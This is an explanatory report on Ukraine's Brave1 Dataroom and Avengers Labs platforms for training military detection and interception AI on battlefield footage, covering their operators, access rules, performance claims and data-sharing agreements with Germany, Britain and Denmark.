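# Brave1 Dataroom and Ukraine's battlefield data for training military AI

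## What Brave1 Dataroom is and who runs it

Brave1 Dataroom is a secure environment in which Ukrainian defence companies train and test artificial intelligence models on images from the war with Russia. Companies bring their models into the Dataroom and work on them there, but cannot download the data. The Dataroom opened on 20 January 2026 and runs on software from Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis systems for armed forces, intelligence services and businesses. The images show aerial targets, especially the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. Companies use the images to build models that spot such drones and guide interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight.

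Ukraine's Defence Ministry also has its own training platform, Avengers Labs, which has a larger and more varied stock of images than Brave1 Dataroom. Ukrainian companies gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026, and in November Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, announced that the two platforms would merge. Nearly all public information about them comes from the Ukrainian government, which runs both and wants companies and allies to sign up.

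### How a detection model learns

A detection model takes in an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "Shahed" or "bird" and a confidence score. Developers train it with annotated frames rather than handwritten rules for telling a drone from a bird. These frames are still images from video in which someone has marked and named the objects. For each frame, the training program measures how far the model's boxes are from the annotation, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this over a great many frames.

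Training a model takes a great many labelled images because the same object rarely looks the same twice. A Shahed fills much of the picture up close but only a few pixels at long range. A thermal camera shows it as a warm smudge, while an ordinary camera at noon shows a dark triangle. Cloud, rain, dusk and the angle of approach also change the pixels, which are all the model has to work with. If every Shahed in the training set flies across a clear sky, the model may associate the label partly with clear sky and then miss the drone on an overcast evening. Variety matters as much as quantity, because a thousand consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical and add little more than a single image would.

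A private company cannot easily film any of this itself. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine invited firms to join Avengers Labs and argued that they would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of that scale and quality. The ministry was promoting Avengers Labs, but its claim is plausible because a start-up cannot stage real attacks by Russian drones.

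Hubina (2026), in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, lists training, fine-tuning and validating models as uses of the Dataroom. Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on a different and usually much larger set of images, perhaps everyday photographs. The model can already pick out edges, shapes and textures, and a shorter round of training on battlefield frames adapts it to recognize drones. A company can use the same method to update a working model when Russia changes a drone's shape or paint.

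Validation means checking a model on annotated frames that it did not see in training. Otherwise, a model that had only memorised its training images would look excellent. The two most important measures are recall, the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real targets. Suppose a test set contains 100 drones, and a model draws 120 boxes, of which 90 fall on drones. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. A missed drone may reach a city, while a false alarm may send an interceptor after a bird. Developers can usually raise one measure, while lowering the other, by changing how confident the model must be before it reports a box, so neither measure is very informative on its own.

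### The bodies behind the platforms

Five institutions and one company are involved in the Dataroom, and official accounts differ a little on who leads it. In *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine presented the launch as its own, together with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the Armed Forces, the Scientific Research Institute of Military Intelligence and Palantir, and described the project as part of Brave1. *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*, on the government website Digital State UA, names Brave1 as the body that carries out the project and does not list the digital ministry as a partner. Most likely, the Defence Ministry sponsors the project and Brave1 does the daily work, which would make the two accounts compatible.

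Brave1 funds and connects developers of military technology, in AI and many other fields, and tests their products. With the Ministry of Digital Transformation it launched Brave1 Market, an online marketplace. Janes, the defence publisher, counted more than 1,000 products there, from aerial drones and ground robots to electronic warfare equipment and software. Brave1 also runs grant competitions and has begun seeking to work with large foreign manufacturers. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*, Brave1's leaders explained that they had worked mostly with small and medium-sized firms and risked losing knowledge and opportunities without the big contractors. A shared platform for training AI suits Brave1 because few small firms could obtain battlefield images on their own.

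The other partners' roles are less clear. Service members collected the material used in the Dataroom's datasets, so the Armed Forces are at least the source of the images. Neither launch account explains what the military intelligence institute contributes or which body labels the images.

The Dataroom runs on software supplied by Palantir. Louis Mosley, the company's executive vice president for the UK and Europe, told Digital State UA that the arrangement gives Ukrainian engineers both advanced military software and unique wartime data. The data are Ukraine's own. What Palantir receives in return is disputed.

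A different organisation, the Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, built Avengers Labs. The same team built DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which combines reports and drone video to show commanders where enemy forces are. According to ArmyInform's *Over 100 Ukrainian defence-tech firms use Brave1 Dataroom to train AI* (2026), the military also uses DELTA to analyse battlefield data and predict enemy activity. Most of the images in Avengers Labs come directly from DELTA. The Center therefore controls both the system that gathers the video and the platform that turns it into training data, while Brave1 depends on others for its images.

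### Fedorov, Khmara and the change of minister

Mykhailo Fedorov is the politician most closely tied to the Dataroom. As minister of digital transformation, he was known for online public services and, after Russia's full-scale invasion, for drones. He became defence minister on 14 January 2026 and announced the Dataroom six days later, calling AI a decisive factor on the battlefield and thanking Palantir for its partnership. Preparation must have begun before he took over the ministry, because six days is too short to assemble the datasets and software.

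President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov as defense minister after six months, Livingstone (2026) reported on 15 July in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko also lost her post in the reshuffle, and Fedorov's dismissal followed a meeting with military leaders, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*.

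Zelenskyy reportedly removed Fedorov because of his quarrel with General Oleksandr Syrsky, the commander-in-chief. Osmanqizi (2026), in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister*, cited the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, whose unnamed sources said Zelenskyy could no longer tolerate the two men's dispute over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities. Such sources are weak evidence for a president's motives. The conflict itself is much better established, because Fedorov described it. Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine*, reported that he complained that others had blocked his military reforms, and that he called for changes in the top command.

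Zelenskyy then offered Fedorov a new post as deputy prime minister for military innovation. Fedorov declined, and *Thanks No Thanks* (Chiu and Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that he would accept only a position in which he could have a real impact. Fedorov, who opened the Dataroom as minister, has since set up Mission Defense Partners, a company in the military technology industry that the Dataroom serves. He founded it with Pavlo Yelizarov, the founder of the drone unit Lasar's Group, according to 15min's *Paaiškėjo, kuo užsiima buvęs Ukrainos gynybos ministras Fedorovas*. In late August he also agreed to advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, on defence innovation. He said on Facebook that he would keep working on projects in Ukraine as well, according to *Ukrainian ex-Defense Minister Fedorov becomes adviser to Italian official* (Sukhov, 2026).

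Fedorov's successor is Yevhenii Khmara, a major general of the Security Service of Ukraine who spent more than 15 years in its special operations centre, known as Alpha. Parliament appointed him on 19 August with 312 votes, according to bigmir)net's *Рада призначила Хмару міністром оборони* (2026), which gives 16 July as the end of Fedorov's term. The quarrel over technology did not stop this plan of Fedorov's. The ministry opened Avengers Labs to companies in the almost five weeks between the two ministers, and the merger followed in Khmara's fourth month.

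### From two platforms to one

The Dataroom already held organised collections of ordinary and thermal images when it opened, so Ukrainian forces had been recording and keeping such material before 2026. Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, wrote of millions of hours of battlefield footage. Only a small fraction of it is annotated. The Avengers Labs dataset has five million frames, which would make about 56 hours of continuous video at 25 frames a second. Annotators work on selected stills, and much of the dataset's value comes from the selection and labelling.

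The Dataroom began with the narrow task of helping interceptor drones find, identify and destroy targets by themselves. According to the ministry, interceptors were already working well but needed this autonomy because Russia was sending so many attack drones. The Dataroom's planners always meant to add more data over time. Digital State UA also raised the prospect of using the Dataroom to share battle-tested algorithms with allies.

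The Cabinet of Ministers set the terms of participation in Avengers Labs in March 2026, in Resolution No. 310. By June, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine was describing it in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI* as a platform where Ukrainian and international companies could train models on millions of frames. The platform formally opened to Ukrainian firms in August, after the first companies had signed licensing agreements with the ministry. The OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is dated 10 August.

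For the next three and a half months Ukraine ran two training platforms side by side.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Brave1, with the Defence Ministry and other state bodies | The Defence Ministry, through the Center that built DELTA |
| Software | Palantir's | The Center's own platform |
| Data | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds | More than 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, mostly from DELTA |
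| Permitted users | Ukrainian defence developers who pass a security check | Ukrainian companies with a ministry licence; partner countries |
| Opening | 20 January 2026 | August 2026, for Ukrainian companies |

Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs both hold images of Shaheds, so a company building an interceptor had reason to apply to both, through separate procedures. But Avengers Labs also covers ground targets, including people, so models trained there can be used in attack drones as well as air defence. It also had a legal route for foreign partners from early on, while the Dataroom admitted only Ukrainian developers at its launch.

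Brave1 announced the Dataroom's merger with Avengers Labs on Instagram on 26 November. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026), Avengers Labs will become the main environment for training and testing AI for Ukraine's defence forces. In effect, the ministry's platform is absorbing the Dataroom.

*Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, a report published the following day in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, gives the Defence Ministry's reasons for combining the platforms. The ministry expects the combined data and technology to help improve military models faster, with computer vision for aerial targets still the main focus. Developers are to get wider access to data and to tools for checking their models. Foreign partners are to join under agreements between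 governments, as Britain and Denmark have begun to do. The Dataroom brings a community of more than 130 companies and over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, by the ministry's count. Avengers Labs brings the larger dataset and a steady supply of new frames from DELTA.

The magazine's report gives no completion date for the merger and does not specify whether companies already cleared for the Dataroom will need a separate licence under Resolution No. 310. Such a requirement could mean a new review for more than a hundred firms.

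The largest gap is that no available source establishes whether Palantir will keep a role in the merged platform. Компьютерное Обозрение does not mention the company. The choice of Avengers Labs as the main environment suggests a smaller role for Palantir, since the ministry's own engineers built that system. But the ministry could also keep Palantir's software for the work on aerial targets, or connect it to the new platform.

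## From combat footage to a trained model

### Collecting and labelling the images

Ukrainian drones recorded the Avengers Labs images on combat flights. By March 2026 the dataset held millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). If the five million frames that the ministry reported in August came from a similar number of flights, each flight contributed between 50 and 500 frames on average. Taking so few from each flight makes the dataset more varied, because the frames come from many days, places and cameras. Thousands of daylight cameras supplied the data, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

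Resilience Media, a defence technology publication, reported at the launch that the Dataroom's collection primarily showed Shaheds. By June the collection had expanded to cover various types of aerial target in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry did not say how many frames it contained.

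Even for Avengers Labs, the total doesn't show how much useful data any one developer gets. Ruslan Prylypko heads command and control information systems at Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped to develop Ukraine's military drones. He told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that a company building a system to intercept Shaheds needs thousands of images of them from different angles and has no use for images of tanks or trenches. Careful tagging lets the company find the images it needs. If one frame in a hundred showed a Shahed, the company would have 50,000 useful frames out of five million. No available source breaks the total down by type of target.

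The labels also limit what a model can learn. If annotators write only "tank", a model can learn to find tanks but not to tell a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one, and both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. If an annotator misses a Shahed in a training frame, the error pushes the model towards ignoring Shaheds. The same error in a test frame makes a correct detection look like a false alarm. Large annotation projects often have a second person check a sample of the frames. The ministry has described its frames as annotated without explaining how anyone checks them.

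Even well-labelled images become outdated, because Russian forces often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage structures to their vehicles. Elena Davlikanova warned in the CEPA article that an AI system trained on older information may then fail to recognise a tank. Developers can easily overlook this problem if the test frames are as old as the training frames, because the model's score stays high while its performance at the front gets worse.

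The usual remedy is to split the data by date, for example by training on frames up to June and testing on frames from July. This also stops near-identical frames from the same flight from appearing in both sets, which would inflate the score. Avengers Labs suits such tests because new material keeps arriving from DELTA. Monthly scores would show how quickly models lose accuracy, and so how often a company needs to come back and retrain them. The ministry's August announcement of the platform doesn't include such scores.

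### Applying for access

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine requires companies to pass a security compliance procedure for the Dataroom. Much more is public about Avengers Labs, because its terms are in Cabinet Resolution No. 310. The government adopted the resolution on 12 March 2026, and Yulia Svyrydenko, then prime minister, announced it as an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a briefing by the law firm Asters, summarises the terms in detail.

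Applicants generally need existing standing in the defence sector. Eligible groups include suppliers to the ministry's procurement service, contractors under state defence contracts, enterprises officially designated as critical to the armed forces, and firms in the electronic register for state contracts. A start-up that has never sold to the military would presumably have to join the register first.

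The company must then pass the vetting criteria. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine published four of them in August and referred applicants to the resolution for the rest:

- The company has no ties to Russia among its owners, managers or beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control or profit from it.
- It owns no business in Russia.
- It is under no international or Ukrainian sanctions.
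- It neither has premises nor operates in occupied territory.

According to Asters, a company applies by sending the ministry a free-form letter of proposal, with details of the company and its chief executive and documents showing that it meets the criteria. The ministry has 30 days to review the letter. If it approves the company, it starts work on an access agreement. Davlikanova estimated that the innovation cycle at the front lasts months, or sometimes weeks, so a 30-day review could take as long as a whole cycle. That delay is probably acceptable if a company has to go through the review only once.

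Ukrainian companies may use the ministry's software for free to train, configure and test AI models and to assess their quality. The right is non-exclusive, so competitors can get the same access. Each agreement must set the territory and duration of use, the rules on confidentiality and subcontractors, how the ministry monitors compliance, and the liability for breaches. Duration matters more than it would for an ordinary software licence, because a company's model becomes increasingly outdated after it loses access.

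Each company's agreement with the ministry most likely decides who owns the model it trains. Ownership is not among the mandatory clauses that Asters listed, and the free licence covers the ministry's intellectual property, whereas a model trained with it is a new product. In April 2026 the government approved a policy on intellectual property in the defence industry, and Asters advised companies to settle in their contracts who owns the results of development. Asters also reported that AI models developed under the project count as military-purpose goods and that their transfer abroad remains subject to export control.

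### Working inside the secure environment

Resolution No. 310 gives companies access to software through which they can process the data. As in the Dataroom, the ministry's images stay inside the system. The resolution bars any direct access that would let a company extract, copy, transfer or publish them.

This arrangement makes some of the work harder because developers normally improve a detection model by looking at the frames it got wrong. If a model keeps mistaking birds for Shaheds at dusk, a developer who can see the frames may notice the pattern in minutes, but one who sees only an overall score may miss it unless the platform also reports scores by time of day, sensor and type of target. Fedorov described the ministry's platform as a way to train neural networks without direct access to sensitive databases, but his description doesn't make clear whether developers can view individual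 frames without downloading them.

The trained model eventually has to leave the environment. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and a distant server, so a drone that recognises targets by itself must carry the model on board. The company therefore takes away the model's parameters but not the frames. The published accounts do not cover who approves a model's release, what checks it goes through or how long they take. If the checks are slow, a company's update could reach the front too late even if its data is excellent.

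### From 80 models to more than 1,000

In May 2026 Fedorov met Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and gave the first figures for the Dataroom's output. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) reported him as saying that more than 100 companies were "already training 80+ models" to detect and intercept aerial targets. In November the ministry said more than 130 companies had developed over 1,000 models, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

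By these figures, the number of companies grew by about 30 per cent in six months while the number of models grew more than twelvefold, raising the average from fewer than one model per company to nearly eight. Some of that growth may be real, since companies that had only just gained access in the spring had time to finish their first models and start on others.

But the two counts probably measure different things. Fedorov counted models in training, and the November figure is for models that companies had developed. dev.ua's *In the joint project of Palantir and the Ministry of Defense* reported the May figure as 80 different models, which suggests separate projects. Developers also call each version they train a "model", so a company that tries five settings on each of two types of camera has ten models and perhaps one product. If the November count includes versions, 130 companies could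 reach 1,000 without a large increase in useful systems.

The November wording also leaves unclear where the models were developed. It describes companies in the Dataroom that have developed more than 1,000 interception models, but some of those companies may have built models elsewhere or before they joined. The company counts are easier to interpret and show that the Dataroom attracted users quickly. No available source gives the number of models that fly on interceptors.

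### Detecting 70 per cent of targets

The most specific performance claim is about the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's own detection system, which its developers trained on the Avengers Labs dataset. The ministry says the system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night. The system runs in DELTA, where it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams each month. That heavy workload suggests that it is in routine use rather than a demonstration.

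The 70 per cent is a recall figure, and the ministry published no precision figure with it. Suppose a batch of video contains 1,000 real targets. A system with 70 per cent recall finds 700 of them and misses 300. It will also mark some wrecks, tractors and shadows as targets, and the table shows two hypothetical counts of these false alarms.

| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
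| Real targets found | 700 | 700 |
| Real targets missed | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 300 | 6,300 |
| Total detections | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 10% |

The ministry's figure is consistent with seven alerts in ten pointing to a real target, if false alarms are few, or only one in ten, if they are common. In the second case, an analyst would spend most of the day dismissing false alarms, such as tractors. Many false alarms are plausible because drones spend much of their time filming empty fields and roads. At 100,000 streams a month, one false alarm per stream would produce about 3,300 a day.

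The precision a system needs depends on its use. The ministry described two common uses for models trained on the Avengers Labs data. In one, an operator selects a target and the drone adjusts its own course during the final approach, so the model mainly has to track the target. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts according to the logic of its mission. A false alarm there could lead to an attack on the wrong object, while a false alarm in DELTA may waste a few seconds of an analyst's time. A recall figure from DELTA's video analysis cannot show that a model is good enough to choose targets.

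It is also unclear what counts as detecting a target. A tank may stay in view for hundreds of frames, and the system might get credit for marking it in only one. A weak model might have a 10 per cent chance of spotting the tank in any one frame. If its chances in different frames were independent, it would have about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of spotting the tank at least once in 12 frames, or about half a second of video. Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice the misses cluster and the gain is smaller. Even so, recall per target can be far higher than recall per frame, and a drone that must follow a moving vehicle depends on recall per frame.

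The phrase "all enemy targets" also needs some caution. Calculating recall requires knowing how many targets the video contained, but annotators can count only those they noticed or learned about later. A well-hidden gun missed by both the annotators and the system is left out of the calculation, so true recall is probably a little lower than the published figure. An average can also hide large differences between types of target. A system that found 90 per cent of tanks and 50 per cent of infantry would score 70 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each.

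CEPA reported that, according to the ministry in March, automatic detection in DELTA supported the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, a figure closer to the effect on the fighting. "Supported" could mean that the system found a target everyone had missed, or that it marked a vehicle the drone's pilot could already see clearly. The figure would be much more informative if the ministry counted these cases separately.

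### Automating 95 per cent of an interception

In June the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that a Brave1 participant had developed technology capable of automating 95 per cent of the interception process. This figure measures how much of the process is automated, not how often interceptions succeed.

The ministry did not explain what the 95 per cent referred to. If an interception lasts ten minutes and a pilot takes control for the last 30 seconds, the technology has automated 95 per cent of the time, but those 30 seconds may decide whether the interceptor hits. Counting the pilot's actions or the stages of the flight would give a different percentage for the same drone. The ministry also did not name the company or link its technology to training in the Dataroom. Brave1 works with many developers, so membership of Brave1 does not establish such a link. The same statement reported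 that new Ukrainian interceptors were already destroying Shaheds autonomously. This is evidence that the technology can work, but the success rate cannot be calculated without the number of attempts.

The same percentage appears among the ministry's goals. After Fedorov met Karp in May, LB.ua (2026) listed these goals as identifying 100 per cent of air targets and intercepting at least 95 per cent of Russian ones. They apply to all of Ukraine's air defence, which also depends on radars, missiles, guns and crews.

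### What the data add

The ministry says real-world data "significantly improves" the accuracy of target recognition, shortens reaction times and makes autonomous interceptors more effective, but it gave no figure for the improvement. The claim is plausible, since a model usually performs better when its training images resemble those it will process in use. No available source reports an independent test of a model from either platform, or a comparison of models trained with and without the Ukrainian data.

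Such a comparison would not be hard to arrange. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one on images from other sources and the other on those images plus frames from Avengers Labs. An outside evaluator would then run both copies on recent frames that neither had seen, set them to produce the same number of false alarms per hour, and compare their recall. The evaluator could do this inside the secure environment without removing any images. There is a good military reason not to publish every result, because Russia could learn from scores by type of target which vehicles were easiest to hide. Publishing only the overall difference in recall would reveal much less, and the ministry has already published an overall recall figure.

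Figures from the air war cannot replace that test. Kyiv Dialogue, which publishes a monitor of Russian air attacks with the data analyst Marcus Welsch and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, counted 7,717 long-range drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in May 2026, or about 250 a day, and found that Ukraine's interception rates were rising. Models trained in the Dataroom, which had been open for four months by then, may have contributed, but more interceptors, better radar coverage, more experienced crews or a change in Russian tactics could also have raised the rates. The monitor's totals also include missiles as well as the drones that the Dataroom's models are meant to stop.

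## Offering the data to allies

### Fedorov's case for the data

Before he became defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov was already arguing that battlefield data could win Ukraine support abroad. In August 2025, as digital minister, he told Reuters that the data was "priceless for any country" and described it as one of Ukraine's "cards" (*Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support*, 2025). He was apparently alluding to Donald Trump, who had told Zelenskyy at the White House that February that he didn't have the cards. Fedorov said demand for the data was very high, but Ukraine was still "very careful" about sharing it and was working out a policy.

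The same interview helps explain why Ukraine had so much data to offer. Fedorov's ministry gave military units points for confirmed kills and destroyed equipment, and the units exchanged these points for drones, jammers and other weapons. Units had received about 500,000 drones this way in a year. Fedorov said the system encouraged them to share data as well as to kill more. Ukraine recorded 820,000 verified strikes on Russian targets in 2025, according to *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data* (Lunden, 2026).

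On 20 January 2026, the day Brave1 Dataroom opened, Fedorov promised allies a system for training their own software on Ukrainian data (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*). The Dataroom admitted only Ukrainian developers, so it was not yet that system.

Ukraine made the offer on 12 March. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Fedorov said partners would train their models on real data from modern warfare, and in return Ukraine would get autonomous systems and other new technology for the front sooner. In *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, Hunder (2026) linked the offer to Ukraine's effort to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of full-scale war.

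Fedorov emphasised a different return in March than he had in August. As a "card", the data benefits Ukraine if allies value it enough to send weapons or money, whatever they do with it afterwards. The March offer benefits Ukraine only if partners build something that works and Ukraine gets to use it.

### Opening the platform to partner countries

Resolution No. 310 gave foreign partners a legal way to use the data, which they can do through Avengers Labs. Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, described the process in *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media. Developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, which runs it on the data. His description suggests that a foreign developer could train a model without seeing any of the footage, although he did not rule out supervised viewing.

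Western countries train military AI on satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies through Green Flag Ventures, told the outlet that Ukraine's advantage was the constant updating of its data. Mock-up targets cannot show the latest modifications that Russian crews have welded onto their tanks.

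### Agreements with Germany, Britain and Denmark

Ukraine signed data agreements with at least three countries in 2026. Only the British and Danish ones concern Avengers Labs by name.

| | Germany | Britain | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 April | 24 August | Announced 17 November |
| Signatories | Defence ministers Fedorov and Boris Pistorius | President Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham | Defence ministers Khmara and Jeppe Bruus (letter of intent); Ukraine's ministry and the Danish Defence AI Centre (access) |
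| What the partner gets | Combat data from DELTA and other systems, for AI and analysis | Access to Avengers Labs for companies and researchers | Access to Avengers Labs to train its own models |
| What Ukraine gets | Joint analysis of German weapons in combat | Help from British universities, researchers and companies | Joint development of AI for both countries' forces |
| Work reported at signing | None | Pilot projects with three start-ups | None |

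The German memorandum covers the PzH 2000 and RCH 155 howitzers and the IRIS-T air defence system. Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine and Germany agree to exchange battlefield data*, quoted Fedorov as saying the analysis would make their use more effective and refine tactics. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange*, promised partners "access" to DELTA data, whereas OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, wrote that the agreement provides for its "transfer". The difference matters because a partner with copies can keep using them after Ukraine ends the cooperation. Neither account describes the technical arrangement.

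Germany also announced a €4 billion military support package at the same consultations. The package may not have been payment for data, since neither account describes it as a condition of the memorandum and Germany was already one of Ukraine's largest donors.

Britain's agreement is political and not legally binding. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, Burnham and Zelenskyy agreed to work through governments, industry and universities, starting with pilots, and to bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months". The declaration signals that Britain will get access to the data, but does not specify which companies may train which models or on what conditions.

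DroneXL (2026) reported that Britain was "paying with more than research help". It pointed to Britain's decision to let the missile manufacturer MBDA release classified information about British components of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine could set up local assembly lines. This is more concrete than a promise of expertise. But the UK government presented it as a separate decision that Burnham had announced before the signing, so calling it payment for data is DroneXL's interpretation.

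The two pilots involve Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding sites, and in August a British defence site was about to receive the technology. The other explores low-power chips for running AI on drones and robots. Neither is an obvious use of the Avengers Labs dataset. Fibre-optic sensors typically pick up vibrations from footsteps, vehicles or digging, and five million drone images would be of little direct help in interpreting those. The British government says the project uses Ukrainian data but doesn't specify which. Ukraine also collects large amounts of acoustic data, which would be a better fit.

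Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* reports that a defence source confirmed three days after the signing that Britain was considering the data for target identification and decision support. This use most resembles the platform's purpose, but Britain had not yet decided on it.

A month later, on 25 September, Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs, especially for technology that works with poor communications or without satellite navigation, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine's ministry said the companies would "soon" be able to train and test models there. It also said, in RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*, that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were already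 using the platform and that three developments tested on it were in use on the battlefield.

The call may be connected to a competition Britain opened earlier that month. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* of 3 September sought computer vision for swarms of autonomous drones and promised successful suppliers "increasingly representative data" as they advanced. The notice does not name Ukraine, but dpa-AFX's *British Companies To Access Key Ukraine Data To Develop AI Drone Swarms* (2026) described the same goal for the Ukrainian data. If the two are connected, companies may not finish models for some time, because the competition's third stage is due in early 2027.

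Denmark signed a letter of intent and an access agreement. The letter provides for a bilateral working group and joint projects with both countries' industries. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), the access agreement lets the Danish military train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside the secure environment and use the results in its own defence projects. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reported that the two countries would develop models for both armed forces. The Danish defence ministry's announcement did not specify what tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready.

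### Whether Britain was first

Britain was probably the first foreign government to get access to Avengers Labs, as both Britain and Ukraine say. Broader claims that Britain was first are wrong or at least doubtful. In September Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, spoke of "world-first access to real battlefield data", but Germany had signed its memorandum five months earlier. Ukraine's ministry had called that memorandum its first agreement with partners on exchanging defence data.

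The German agreement had a forerunner in June 2025, when Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, agreed with Zelenskyy to feed technology data sets from the front into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). It isn't clear whether those data sets included labelled images for AI. Livingstone reported that Ukraine had previously shared combat-derived training data with unnamed allies, and that the new element was access to the infrastructure Ukraine uses for machine learning.

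Foreign companies may also have gained access to the data before any government did. Around June, United24 Media described Avengers Labs as a platform for domestic and foreign developers, though this may have referred only to what the rules allowed, since Ukrainian companies formally gained access only in August. Lunden wrote that month that developers from Ukraine and other countries had been getting access. Lancelot Systems, a German AI company working in Ukraine, had trained its system on "millions" of videos by March, according to Euromaidan Press, which did not identify the source of the videos.

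### Footage from outside the state platforms

Allied companies can get some Ukrainian footage without an agreement between governments. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine, with labels for aerial objects, vehicles and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can use it to train models. The company has a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery.

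The supplier of the footage is not public. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, did not share the sources with DefenseScoop, whose article *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) does not mention Brave1 Dataroom or Avengers Labs. The state platforms are an unlikely source because their rules do not let outsiders take images away. A Ukrainian state body could still have supplied the video by another route.

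The Defence Ministry does not have a monopoly on combat footage, as large archives also exist outside the two platforms. In December 2024 the non-profit OCHI, which gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, had 2 million hours of footage, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024). There is no evidence that OCHI supplied Enabled Intelligence.

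At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video would contain 45 billion frames, or 9,000 times as many as the Avengers Labs dataset. Most of those frames would be near-duplicates, so the difference in useful material is much smaller. Kant did not say how many frames were labelled. A company that needs ordinary examples of vehicles seen from a drone may still find enough in such a collection, but one that needs recent examples has more reason to use Avengers Labs.

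### Sensors against protesters

The British government said the fibre-optic pilot would protect bases "from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". It added that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants could use the technology later. Data Ukraine collected while fighting an invasion could therefore help British authorities detect civilians at home, including political protesters.

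The published terms do not prevent this. The declaration focuses on armed forces and promises safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls in line with national law. It does not restrict domestic surveillance, policing or use against civilians. A clause on respecting each country's sovereignty over its data might give Ukraine grounds to object to a particular use of its images or recordings, but it is much less clear that the clause would cover a finished British sensor. The declaration is also not binding. More detailed agreements could add limits, and British surveillance law applies regardless.

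Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, defended the partnership as a way to "protect our armed forces overseas and our critical infrastructure at home". His statement explains why a base might need better sensors, but not why the government listed protesters among the threats or what would happen to recordings of them.

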